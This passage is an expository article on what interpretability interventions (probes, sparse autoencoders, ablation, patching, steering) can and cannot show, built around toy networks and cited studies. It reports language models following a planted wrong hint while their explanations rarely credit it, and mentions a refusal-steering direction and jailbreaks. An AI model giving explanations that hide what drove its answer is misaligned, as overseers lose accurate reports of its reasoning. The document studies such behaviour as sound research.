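# What an interpretability method can show without proving meaning, completeness or a unique mechanism

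## What interpretability methods measure and the four claims read into them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are called weights. Training sets these weights, so nobody decides in advance what any intermediate number will stand for. The intermediate numbers form vectors called hidden activations. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, computes a vector of 768 numbers at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one), and one of the blocks inside each layer works with 3,072 more. A person cannot read lists like these, so interpretability methods summarize the activations in a simpler form, such as a yes-or-no prediction, a direction in space, a small diagram of components or a sentence of English.

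Researchers can often show that a summary matters to behaviour, because changing the activations it picks out changes what the network does. This doesn't prove that the summary stands for a concept, that it covers the whole computation, or that no other causal description would be correct. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list "causal interpretations that outrun the evidence" among the field's recurring pitfalls.

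### Kinds of summary

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that, leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector at any layer equals the input's own vector plus everything the earlier components have added. Because these contributions add up, a researcher can isolate or remove one of them.

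A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural or a review is favourable, from a network's activations alone. The researcher trains it on activations from many inputs, each labelled with the property. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable from the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the space of activations, and projecting an activation vector $h$ onto it gives one number, $v^\top h$. A subspace is spanned by several directions, so it describes $h$ with several numbers. Researchers moved from single neurons to directions because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

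A sparse autoencoder finds a large number of directions without any labels. It is a separate model with two halves. The encoder $E$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, one direction per entry of $z$. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h),$$

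averaged over the activations from a large body of text. The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum of the absolute values of $z$, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes most entries to zero, so that only a few are active on any one token. The decoder's directions usually have to keep length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink $z$, lengthen the directions to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. What comes out is a dictionary of directions. Concepts appear nowhere in the objective; a person or a language model supplies the names afterwards, by looking at the passages on which an entry is most active and guessing what they have in common. Joshi and colleagues accordingly credit a trained autoencoder with a sparse set of coordinates that fits its training data, and not yet with a unique set of concepts.

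A circuit describes a network's computation. In a graph of the network, with components or features as nodes and information flow as edges, a circuit is a subset that researchers propose as the source of some behaviour. They commonly test it by disabling the rest of the network. Circuit faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone then reproduces what the full network does.

Some newer methods produce text. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It typically starts as a copy of that model, and Barez and colleagues report that this usually works better than starting from a different one.

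Papers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has causal relevance to it. Joshi and colleagues define it as a subspace, and further evidence is needed to show whether that subspace means anything. The claim that a model "has a refusal feature" is therefore much stronger under the first definition than under the second.

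### Interventions

With probes and dictionaries, researchers only observe activations. To find out whether the network uses what these methods pick out, they intervene by changing activations during a run and watching the output.

Ablation removes part of a model's activations by replacing them with other values, since the next layer still needs an input. Zero is the easiest replacement, but the zero point is arbitrary, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that using zero can push a model far outside its usual range of activations. The alternatives are the average value over a set of inputs or the value from another input. These keep the model closer to its usual range but remove less information. For example, an average over a set of English questions removes what differs between the questions but keeps what they share, such as being in English.

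In steering, the researcher instead replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ and checks whether the output changes as the strength $\alpha$ increases.

Patching, or interchange intervention, replaces some of a model's activations on one input with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If this makes "Paris" more likely, the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The choice of sentences limits what the test can detect. Both sentences are in English, so a component that registers only the language appears to have no effect. Using activations from the Italian "Il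 Colosseo è dentro" would reveal its effect.

The swap need not cover a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for patching from input $A$ into input $B$ along a single direction $v$:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

Only the part of $h_B$ that lies along $v$ changes, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

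What the test shows also depends on which run supplies the values. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether those activations are enough to restore it. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations that were replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. The size of any effect depends on the replacement value, the output measure (such as a probability or an accuracy) and the reference inputs, which, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), studies often leave implicit.

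### The four claims

Suppose, then, that an intervention on some summary changes the output. Four claims are in play.

- Functional influence is the claim that a stated intervention changes behaviour by a measured amount on a stated set of inputs, and it answers the question "what happens if someone changes this?"
- A semantic claim is the claim that the summary stands for a particular concept, beyond having effects, and it answers "what is this about?"
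- Circuit completeness is the claim that a proposed circuit leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour, backup routes included, and it answers "is this all of it?"
- Causal uniqueness is the claim that only one causal description meets the stated criteria for the behaviour, and it answers "could a different account pass the same tests?"

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify their question by naming the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer it. They sort questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, interventions and counterfactuals. This precision matters in a well-known case, where researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues accept this result but add that it does not make the direction a unique or exhaustive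 account of how the model represents refusal.

### A network small enough to check by hand

It is hard to tell which of the four claims are true of a language model, because nobody knows the right answer. We can check them in a small network whose computation is fully known. The network takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. Its three hidden units are $h_1 = a$, $h_2 = a$ and $h_3 = b$, and its output is 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. In the available data, $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so only the input pairs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ occur.

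| Input $(a, b)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On every input in the data, $h_3$ equals the output, so a probe that reads only $h_3$ predicts the output with perfect accuracy. But $h_3$ has no functional influence on the output, which depends only on $h_1 + h_2$. Setting $h_3$ to 0 or 1, or swapping in its value from the other input, leaves the output unchanged. The probe's prediction also holds only when $a$ and $b$ agree. On the input (1, 0), the output is 1 but $h_3$ is 0.

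Makelov and colleagues built a three-unit network with a unit of the same sort. On an input $x$, the network's hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals $x$. The first unit copies the input exactly but contributes nothing to the output.

Trained networks can also contain an interpretable variable that has practically no influence on a particular output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a network whose outputs include an estimate of a neutrino's direction. One interpretable entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary was a read-out of the recorded event's quality. Zeroing this entry raised the network's angular error by 0.034 degrees, while zeroing unrelated entries that are active equally often raised it by 0.024 degrees. The second test was a matched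 control, an intervention that resembles the tested one but lacks the variable under test. Amplifying the quality read-outs did not change the direction estimate either.

The unit $h_1$ behaves differently. When $a = 0$, setting $h_1$ to 1 raises the sum from 0 to 1 and turns the output on. When $a = 1$, setting $h_1$ to 0 lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and the output stays on. So $h_1$ has functional influence, but an exact statement of that influence has to specify the intervention and the input. The same is true of $h_2$. A researcher who only ablated the units one at a time would find no effect from either, although swapping both together between the two inputs flips the output every time.

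The output here works as an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for OR gates in general, where restoring either part brings the behaviour back but corrupting only one does nothing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock would have been enough to break it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller recommends switching components off where they are active and on where they are not.

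The toy example probably exaggerates how often this happens in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous redundancy of this kind in a large language model, where several causes of one effect usually add up, so that each contributes a measurable share. Language models do have backup components, which take over when a researcher disables the main one, but these tend to compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding of about 70 per cent compensation, which leaves about 30 per cent of the original effect visible. In a real model, ablation is therefore more likely to understate a component's influence than to hide it altogether.

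We have established that $h_1$ influences the output, but not what it represents. The labels "$h_1$ represents $a$" and "$h_1$ represents $b$" fit the data equally well, since $h_1$ is 1 exactly when $a$ is 1 and exactly when $b$ is 1. The interventions don't distinguish the labels either. Forcing $h_1$ to 1 turns the output on under both labels, and so does copying its value from (1, 1) into (0, 0), because the copied value is 1 in both cases. Distinguishing the labels requires an input on which $a$ and $b$ differ. The unit is 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 1), so "$a$" is the correct label. Either input alone would be enough to show this.

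In this example, the definition $h_1 = a$ gives the answer. A trained network has weights but no such definition, and its data may never include a case where the two candidates differ. Joshi and colleagues discuss a realistic version with sentiment and topic in place of $a$ and $b$. They describe a type of sparse autoencoder that, under certain assumptions, provably recovers the concepts that vary in its training data. If sentiment and topic always change together in that data, the guarantee still holds, but the autoencoder doesn't recover them separately. Better inputs rule out some candidates and leave others. Testing on (1, 0) and (0, 1) can distinguish $a$ from $b$, but not from a third property that happened to accompany $a$ in every test.

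For circuits, any subset of the three hidden units is a candidate, so there are eight, from the empty set to all three units. A candidate passes if the output is still correct on both inputs when the units outside it are set to zero. When $a = 0$, every unit is already 0, so all eight candidates give the correct output. When $a = 1$, the output needs at least one of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the empty set and $\{h_3\}$ fail. The other six reproduce the network's output on both inputs, and two of them, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$, are minimal, meaning that removing any unit makes them fail.

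That count depends on the choice to set excluded units to zero, as well as on the network. If the units outside the candidate instead take the values they have on the other input, then with $\{h_1\}$ kept and $a = 0$, $h_2$ contributes a 1 and the output wrongly turns on.

| Units kept | Correct with the rest at zero | Correct with the rest taken from the other input |
|---|---|---|
| none; $\{h_3\}$ | no | no |
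| $\{h_1\}$; $\{h_2\}$; $\{h_1, h_3\}$; $\{h_2, h_3\}$ | yes | no |
| $\{h_1, h_2\}$; all three | yes | yes |

With all other units set to zero, $\{h_1\}$ has perfect circuit faithfulness but is incomplete, because it omits $h_2$, which keeps the output on when $h_1$ is switched off. The pair $\{h_1, h_2\}$ includes every unit that contributes and gets the same perfect score. A high faithfulness score therefore cannot establish completeness, which requires a test that also detects missing backup units.

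It also cannot establish that a mechanism is unique. Under the zero rule, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ are both minimal circuits with no errors, so two researchers could report different mechanisms and no observation of the output would favour either. Under the rule that borrows values from the other input, the only minimal circuit is $\{h_1, h_2\}$, so whether the answer is unique depends on the criteria as well as on the network. Such ties also occur in networks that were not wired by hand to produce them. An exhaustive search in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found 85 different circuits with perfect accuracy in one small network that computes XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

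## What an intervention on activations shows by itself

An intervention directly tests only one of the four claims, functional influence. But the measured change means little until the researcher states which activations they changed and how, which inputs they used, how they scored the output, and what they compared the score with.

### Stating an influence claim exactly

Let $f_I(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$ under intervention $I$, let $m$ be the score, and let $D$ be the set of inputs. With $I_0$ as the comparison, which may be another intervention or none at all, the estimand is

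$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,m(f_I(x)) - m(f_{I_0}(x))\,\big].$$

A different $I$, $D$, $m$ or $I_0$ gives a different estimand, and the results can differ greatly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network of 27 million parameters that solves grid puzzles by updating two internal states over 16 steps. It updates the low-level state more often than the high-level state, and reads its answer from the high-level state. On maze puzzles, setting the high-level state to zero at every step reduced the share of grid cells filled in correctly by 0.8 percentage points and the share of mazes with a valid path from start to goal by 32.5 points. Most cells in a maze are walls and open floor that the network only has to copy, so a broken path hardly affects the share of correct cells.

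The measured effect depends on the kind of intervention. Setting the low-level state to zero at any single step never lowered the share of valid paths by more than 4.5 points. Replacing it with the low-level state from a different maze lowered that share by 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onward. Perhaps the network can rebuild a missing state in the remaining steps, whereas a state from another maze gives it wrong information. Since these results can support either a small or a large influence for the low-level state, any claim about its influence should specify the intervention.

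An average over inputs can also combine cases in which an intervention should have different effects. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) discusses interventions on what a model encodes about a place, such as its continent. Intervening on the continent should change the model's answer to a question about the continent but not its answer to a question about the language. An intervention that did this perfectly would change half the answers in an equal mix of both questions, so on average it would look as if it worked half the time.

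### Pearl's three levels and the example of refusal

Pearl's causal ladder sorts questions by the kind of evidence that could answer them. An associational question is about which things occur together. An interventional question is about what happens on average when someone changes one of them. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a single past case if one thing had been different. Evidence from one level is not enough by itself to answer a question from a higher one.

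Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal. In the table below, $h$ is a model's activations at some layer, and $y$ is 1 when the model refuses a request and 0 when it complies. The expression $do(h := \tilde h)$ means that the researcher overwrites $h$ with $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

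| Level | Question | Quantity | What an answer licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$ | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change refusal? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ against $p(y)$ | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
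| Counterfactual | On one prompt $x_0$ that jailbroke the model, what change would have caused refusal? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ | That change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

A probe may predict refusal almost perfectly from $h$ even if no later computation uses $h$. This can happen when an earlier layer computes something else, such as whether the request mentions weapons, that affects both $h$ and the decision to refuse. Overwriting $h$ tests whether $h$ itself affects refusal, because it breaks the link between $h$ and whatever came before it.

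Counterfactual questions are hard to answer in medicine because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. They are easier to answer for a neural network, because a researcher can run the identical prompt again with one edit and see whether the model refuses. This shows only what that edit does, whereas people usually want to know about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, the researcher also needs grounds for thinking that the edit changes recognition of harm and nothing else that matters. Joshi and colleagues place the meaning of a feature at this third, counterfactual level, so the interventional evidence that most studies collect cannot establish it.

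### Information that the network may not use

The step from association to intervention fails in practice as well as in principle. After training probes on HRM's states, Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions that the probes had found. For a probe direction $\hat w$ of length one, the edit is

$$z \leftarrow z - (z^\top \hat w)\,\hat w,$$

which deletes the part of the state $z$ that lies along $\hat w$ and leaves the rest. As a control they deleted the same number of randomly drawn directions. At the last step, linear probes could tell from the high-level state whether a Sudoku cell broke the row, column or box rule with about 88 per cent accuracy, and whether a maze solution contained a valid path with 95.7 per cent accuracy. Yet deleting the probe directions changed performance by close to zero, about as much as deleting random ones. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at every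 step, by comparison, cost 19.3 points of accuracy on Sudoku cells.

Some of those probe accuracies are less impressive when compared with a baseline. HRM finds a valid path in roughly 93 per cent of mazes, so always answering yes would be right about 93 per cent of the time. HRM also fills in about 82 per cent of Sudoku cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would do about as well as the probe for whether a cell is correct, which scored 82.5 per cent. Probes for other variables easily beat the baseline. One could read the digit in a cell, a choice among ten options, with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

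The experiment is evidence that the directions it tested do not affect HRM's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that HRM does not use the variables the probes read, because a variable may be readable along many directions. When the researchers trained the same probe from five random starting points, the directions they got for some maze variables had almost nothing in common. For whether a cell is a dead end, the average cosine similarity between directions was 0.02, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, although the probes were right 83.5 per cent of the time. If several nearly perpendicular directions all reveal the variable, the network can still use the others after one is deleted.

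The same paper shows that a large effect can be as uninformative as a small one. Rodrigues and Kang trained sparse autoencoders on HRM's states and deleted the 50 most strongly active dictionary entries. Sudoku accuracy fell by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points when they deleted 50 entries at random. In a version of HRM trained with a more exact gradient calculation, both deletions lowered accuracy by 29.6 points. Someone who ran only the first deletion in that model might well have concluded that those 50 features were vital for Sudoku. The random deletion shows that the top-ranked entries mattered no more than random ones, even though deleting them had a real effect. The top-ranked set did clearly more damage than a random one only when 16 entries were deleted, 3.1 points against 2.1, and the difference was gone at 32.

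Language models can show the same gap between reading a variable and controlling behaviour with it. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after losing money on paper, in the hope of winning it back, and less once their losses have been settled. They wrote matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or closed, and recorded the activations of Google's language model Gemma 3 4B at layer 18. They then subtracted the average activation on open prompts from the average on closed ones to get a direction.

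This direction generalised well. In 91.1 per cent of 756 pairs not used to construct it, the closed prompt lay further along it than the open one. The figure was 80.6 per cent on 324 pairs in which the model had to choose a wager or an investment risk. Walsh and Barkett then steered the model along the direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing towards "closed" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but the median change was zero each time. Pushing towards "open" also raised the average wager, by 12 francs, although opposite pushes should have had opposite effects if the direction controlled risk-taking.

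Across all prompts in their data, a position one standard deviation further along the direction was associated with a wager 84 francs higher, a highly significant result. After the researchers controlled for the subject matter, the size of the sum and other features of the prompt, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in position and the change in wager was only 0.07. Certain kinds of prompt evidently produced both high positions and high wagers.

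Walsh and Barkett argue that weak pushes don't explain the failed steering, because even a weak push should have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. This argument isn't convincing without error bars, which they don't report. If the true effect were a couple of francs in each direction, random variation could easily hide the reversal. The experiment was also limited to one layer of one model and to pushes at the final token, and malformed answers left only about 480 of 648 comparisons usable. In a separate test, they asked the model to label each scenario as realized or paper. Steering in one direction raised the share of "realized" labels from 14 to 20 per cent, and steering in the other lowered it to 12 per cent. That test had flaws, including repeated instructions in some prompts, but it is weak evidence that the direction has some influence on a judgement about realization,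 even if it doesn't influence wagers. A claim that a direction has influence therefore has to name the behaviour it influences.

Researchers can get much stronger control by searching for directions by their effects instead of by what they predict. Muratore and Mathis train a subspace so that changing it alters a model's answer in a prescribed way. When they trained for both localization and control, the model gave the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of held-out cases. But searching by effect can also find effects that the network never produces without intervention.

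### An effect through a route the network does not use

A network could have activations $(x, 0)$ on input $x$ and output the second number, which is always 0. The first number equals the input but has no effect on the output. An intervention that changed the second number would change the output, even though that number is the same for every input.

Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking values from a donor input $x'$. The donor's activations project onto $v$ as $x'/\sqrt{2}$ and the recipient's as $x/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds the difference between them, times $v$:

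$$(x, 0) + \frac{x' - x}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \left( \frac{x' + x}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2} \right).$$

The patch changes the output from 0 to $(x' - x)/2$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, for example, the patched activations are $(3, 2)$ and the output is 2. The effect is real, and its size depends on the donor's value as one would expect if the direction carried $x$ to the output. But the second coordinate is 0 on every ordinary input. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to the second.

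Comparing the diagonal with random directions would not expose the problem. A direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis moves the output by $\sin\theta\cos\theta\,(x' - x)$, which is largest at 45 degrees. So the diagonal has a larger effect than almost every random direction, and a search for the direction with the largest effect will return exactly the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues made this charge against subspace patching in 2023, and called the result an interpretability illusion. Their criticism covered distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a subspace that, when swapped between inputs, produces the outputs a researcher's hypothesis predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. As Muratore and Mathis point out, the predicted answer is the only part of the hypothesis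 used in this score. The score therefore cannot penalise a subspace for producing the right answer by an unnatural route. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues built, where the silent unit counts twice towards the output, the diagonal patch moves the output from $x$ to exactly $x'$ and would get a perfect score.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations could also meet it. They attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues had reported in real models to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated.

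Makelov and colleagues are right that a change in the output does not show which route the network normally uses. The two-number example proves this, and better training would not change the arithmetic. But Wu and colleagues are also right that a direction is not suspect just because part of it lies in coordinates that do not affect the output. Suppose the activations are $(x, x)$, so that they vary along the diagonal, and the output still depends only on the second number. The first component of the diagonal direction still has no effect on the output, but patching along the diagonal gives $(x', x')$, exactly the activations the network computes on the donor input, and the output correctly becomes $x'$.

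Two further checks distinguish these examples. The first is to patch each coordinate separately. With $(x, 0)$, patching either coordinate alone has no effect, and the output changes only when the patch follows a direction that mixes the two. With $(x, x)$, patching the second coordinate alone produces the whole effect. The second check is to compare the patched activations with those that ordinary inputs produce, since $(3, 2)$ never occurs in the first network while $(5, 5)$ occurs in the second. In a trained network, a learned direction could easily be a mixture of both cases. For $(x, 0)$ and $(x, x)$ alike, patching along the diagonal changes the output by the stated amount, so the influence claim is true. With $(x, 0)$, however, the network does not use this direction to carry $x$ to its output.

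### Comparing an effect with a matched control

The comparison $I_0$ lets a researcher rule out competing explanations for an effect. If $I_0$ is "do nothing", any sufficiently disruptive intervention will appear to matter. A matched control guards against this. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) builds its study around such controls, which overturned several promising results.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether a language model, when asked to explain an answer it has just given, draws on whatever caused the answer or makes up a plausible story from the answer alone. He needed answers with a known cause, so he took 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult test questions for language models, and put a hint naming a wrong option before each one: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)."

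Adding the hint to a question raised the rate at which models chose the named option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 29.7 in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the four. The explanations attributed the answer to the hint only 6.4 per cent of the time in Qwen3-8B and less than 2 per cent of the time in the other three models. However, the computation could still draw on the hint without the explanation mentioning it.

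To look inside, Eftekharizadeh compared runs in which the hint named X with runs in which it named another wrong option, X′. He kept the answer under discussion fixed at X, asked the model why it had chosen X, and read its probabilities for the first word of the explanation. If $p$ is that distribution in the normal run, $p^*$ the distribution after an intervention, and $p'$ the distribution when the hint really names X′, then the score is

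$$\Delta = \frac{\langle p^* - p,\; u \rangle}{\langle p' - p,\; u \rangle}, \qquad u = \log p' - \log p.$$

A score of 1 means the intervention moved the model as far as changing the hint itself would, and 0 means it made no difference in that direction.

Before turning to directions, Eftekharizadeh copied whole components' activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B this gave a score of 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the hint. Copying from a run whose hint named the other option gave almost the same score, 0.189. The effect therefore did not depend on what the hint said, and the first score was not evidence that copying carried over information about the hint. He traced the effect to misaligned tokens, which put activations from the hint's words onto unrelated words. After he fixed the alignment, the scores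 from the two source runs differed by −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Copying from a run whose hint named a nonexistent option still had a clear effect, but the effect was again not specific to the option named.

Ranking components by their individual effects gave a similarly fragile result. On one set of questions, the top 24 components accounted for 2.42 times as much of the effect on the explanation as random components of the same kinds. On an independent set, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

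His main test used directions in the residual stream. For each question, he took the activations at the token where the model is about to answer and subtracted those under one hint from those under the other. He used these differences to estimate how each option shifts the activations, which gave him a direction for each change from X to X′. In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimated shifts reproduced about 95 per cent of the variation in the differences on held-out questions ($R^2 = 0.95$), so the option named by the hint was highly decodable. He chose the layer by this fit and never by the effect of an intervention, so that he couldn't pick the layer where the intervention happened to work.

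Erasing the component along this direction in Llama-3.2-3B moved the score by 0.0028, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. This is 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the hint, and it was the largest effect that any of the recovered directions produced on the held-out test questions. Was it specific to the hint? Eftekharizadeh compared it with two controls:

- A random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations did nothing similar. The hint direction beat it in all three repetitions, with intervals that excluded zero.
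- A direction from the same fitting procedure, run on the same activations but with the option labels scrambled, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

A study that had included only the random direction as a control would have reported a success. Eftekharizadeh had set a rule beforehand that a control must reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its confidence interval, and the scrambled direction failed this test by a wide margin. Erasing a direction deletes whatever the activations have along it, so two directions of equal length can delete very different amounts. Here the scrambled direction deleted 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the real one, so a larger edit does not explain the failure.

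But this control is harder to interpret than its name suggests. Scrambling the labels removes the match between directions and options, but the scrambled fit still uses the differences that arose from changing the hint. Since the option shifts make up about 95 per cent of the variation in those differences, a random mixture of them probably still lies mostly in the part of activation space that distinguishes the options, and deleting it may delete real information about the hint. The result shows that the direction for a particular pair of options doesn't have much more effect than others from the same source. It doesn't show whether those directions matter because they carry the hint or because the procedure tends to find sensitive directions. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test and notes another mismatch, that scrambling creates many more distinct pairs of options than the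 original data contained. Some specific effect may also remain, since the hint direction did reliably more than the scrambled one in two of the three repetitions.

The other models failed in other ways. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the hint direction had no measurable effect, despite an $R^2$ of 0.94. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component along the direction with its value under the other hint had an effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero but only about 0.01% of the effect of changing the hint.

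### The one model that passed

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models, under the same rules, and it met his criterion. Erasure had no clear effect, but replacement moved the score by 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075). The hint direction had a larger effect than both controls in all three repetitions, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of that effect.

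Replacing the component along the hint direction changed the activations about three times as much as replacing it along the scrambled direction, and about twelve times as much as along the random one. A larger edit may have a larger effect regardless of what it carries. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, which is only a rough guess, the scrambled direction would have reproduced between 40 and 65 per cent of the effect at equal size, a range that includes the limit of one half. Eftekharizadeh did not make this adjustment. He reported the pass together with the mismatch in edit sizes, and left a test with equal edits to a later study.

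A second weakness in the design affects every model. Because the answer stays fixed at X, changing the hint from X to X′ changes both which option the expert recommends and whether the expert agrees with the answer. A model might well begin its explanation differently when it has to defend an answer the expert disagrees with. So even a clean pass would show only sensitivity to this combined change, not that the computation tracks which option the hint named. Also, on questions where the model had resisted the hint, the researcher was asking it to justify an answer it hadn't chosen.

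The results for Llama-3.2-1B also show why it helps to fix the analysis in advance. On a smaller preliminary set of questions, erasure had an effect of 0.0018 with an interval that excluded zero, and neither control had a clear effect. If the study had stopped there, it would have reported a positive result. On the final test set, the estimate was −0.0006 and its interval included zero.

### What a failed control leaves open

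The models' explanations may still use the hint despite these failures. Eftekharizadeh takes a failed control to support only the verdict "not established". His interventions changed one direction at one token, or copied whole components between runs. Information could travel through a different subspace, in a nonlinear form, or through several tokens at once, and the study's edits would not have detected it. The choice of layer also makes an effect harder to find. The layer where the hint is easiest to decode is likely to be an early one, close to where the words of the hint entered, and the best layers were the second and third. Later computation may rely on another version of the information.

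Rodrigues and Kang showed that intervening on particular probe directions in HRM had no more effect than intervening on random ones, and Walsh and Barkett showed that intervening on one direction at one layer of Gemma did not reliably change wagers. Neither result shows that the network doesn't use the variable at all. To show that, a researcher would need interventions that covered every plausible route and were sensitive enough to detect an effect worth caring about. A narrow interval around zero helps to show sensitivity, but only for the route tested.

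Successes need similar care, because beating a control rules out only the explanations it was designed to test. A random direction tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and a donor with a different value tests whether any foreign activations would. Neither control shows whether the edits were equal in size or whether the patched activations could occur naturally. The diagonal patch in the two-number network would pass a test with different donors, because its effect depends on the donor's value.

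### The sentence that a controlled intervention supports

A controlled intervention shows how much a specific edit at a specific place in one network changed a score, on average over the inputs tested, compared with a control matched in specified respects. Claims that the network "represents" or "uses" something, or that the intervention has identified "the mechanism", need evidence beyond this comparison.

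Eftekharizadeh's largest effect came from erasing the fitted hint direction in Llama-3.2-3B at the last token before the answer. On average over 335 test questions, this moved the model's probabilities for the first word of its explanation by 0.28 per cent as much as changing the hint did. Erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels, with an edit of similar size, moved them 61 to 76 per cent as far as erasing the hint direction did.

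## What it takes to say that a feature stands for a concept

Eftekharizadeh's measurement would have been the same if he had called the hint direction "direction 7". A more suggestive name can imply a claim about meaning that nobody has tested. Suppose a team calls an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary the "honesty feature". They could mean three things.

- The name is a handle, easier to remember than the entry's number, and implies nothing about honesty.
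- The name is a prediction that the entry will be active on honest statements and inactive on others. New texts can refute it.
- The name is a claim about content: the network represents honesty by means of this entry.

Suppose the entry stays inactive on an honest but evasively worded confession. The confession is a counterexample if the label is a prediction, but if the label is a claim about content, the confession may show instead that the network misclassified an honest statement as dishonest. Someone who switches between these readings can explain away every failure of the label, so a claim about content needs its own conditions.

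### Conditions for content

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and turns them into tests for language models. Harding uses "representation" to mean something that helps to explain what a system does and supports claims such as "if it had not represented this property, it would have failed at the task". This is a stronger sense than the one common in machine learning, where researchers often call any internal vector a representation.

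Her setting is a task, meaning a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. The early layers turn each input into an activation vector $h$, and the later layers turn $h$ into an output. Let $Z$ be a property of the inputs, such as whether a sentence has a singular subject. The activations represent $Z$ if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about $Z$.
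- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
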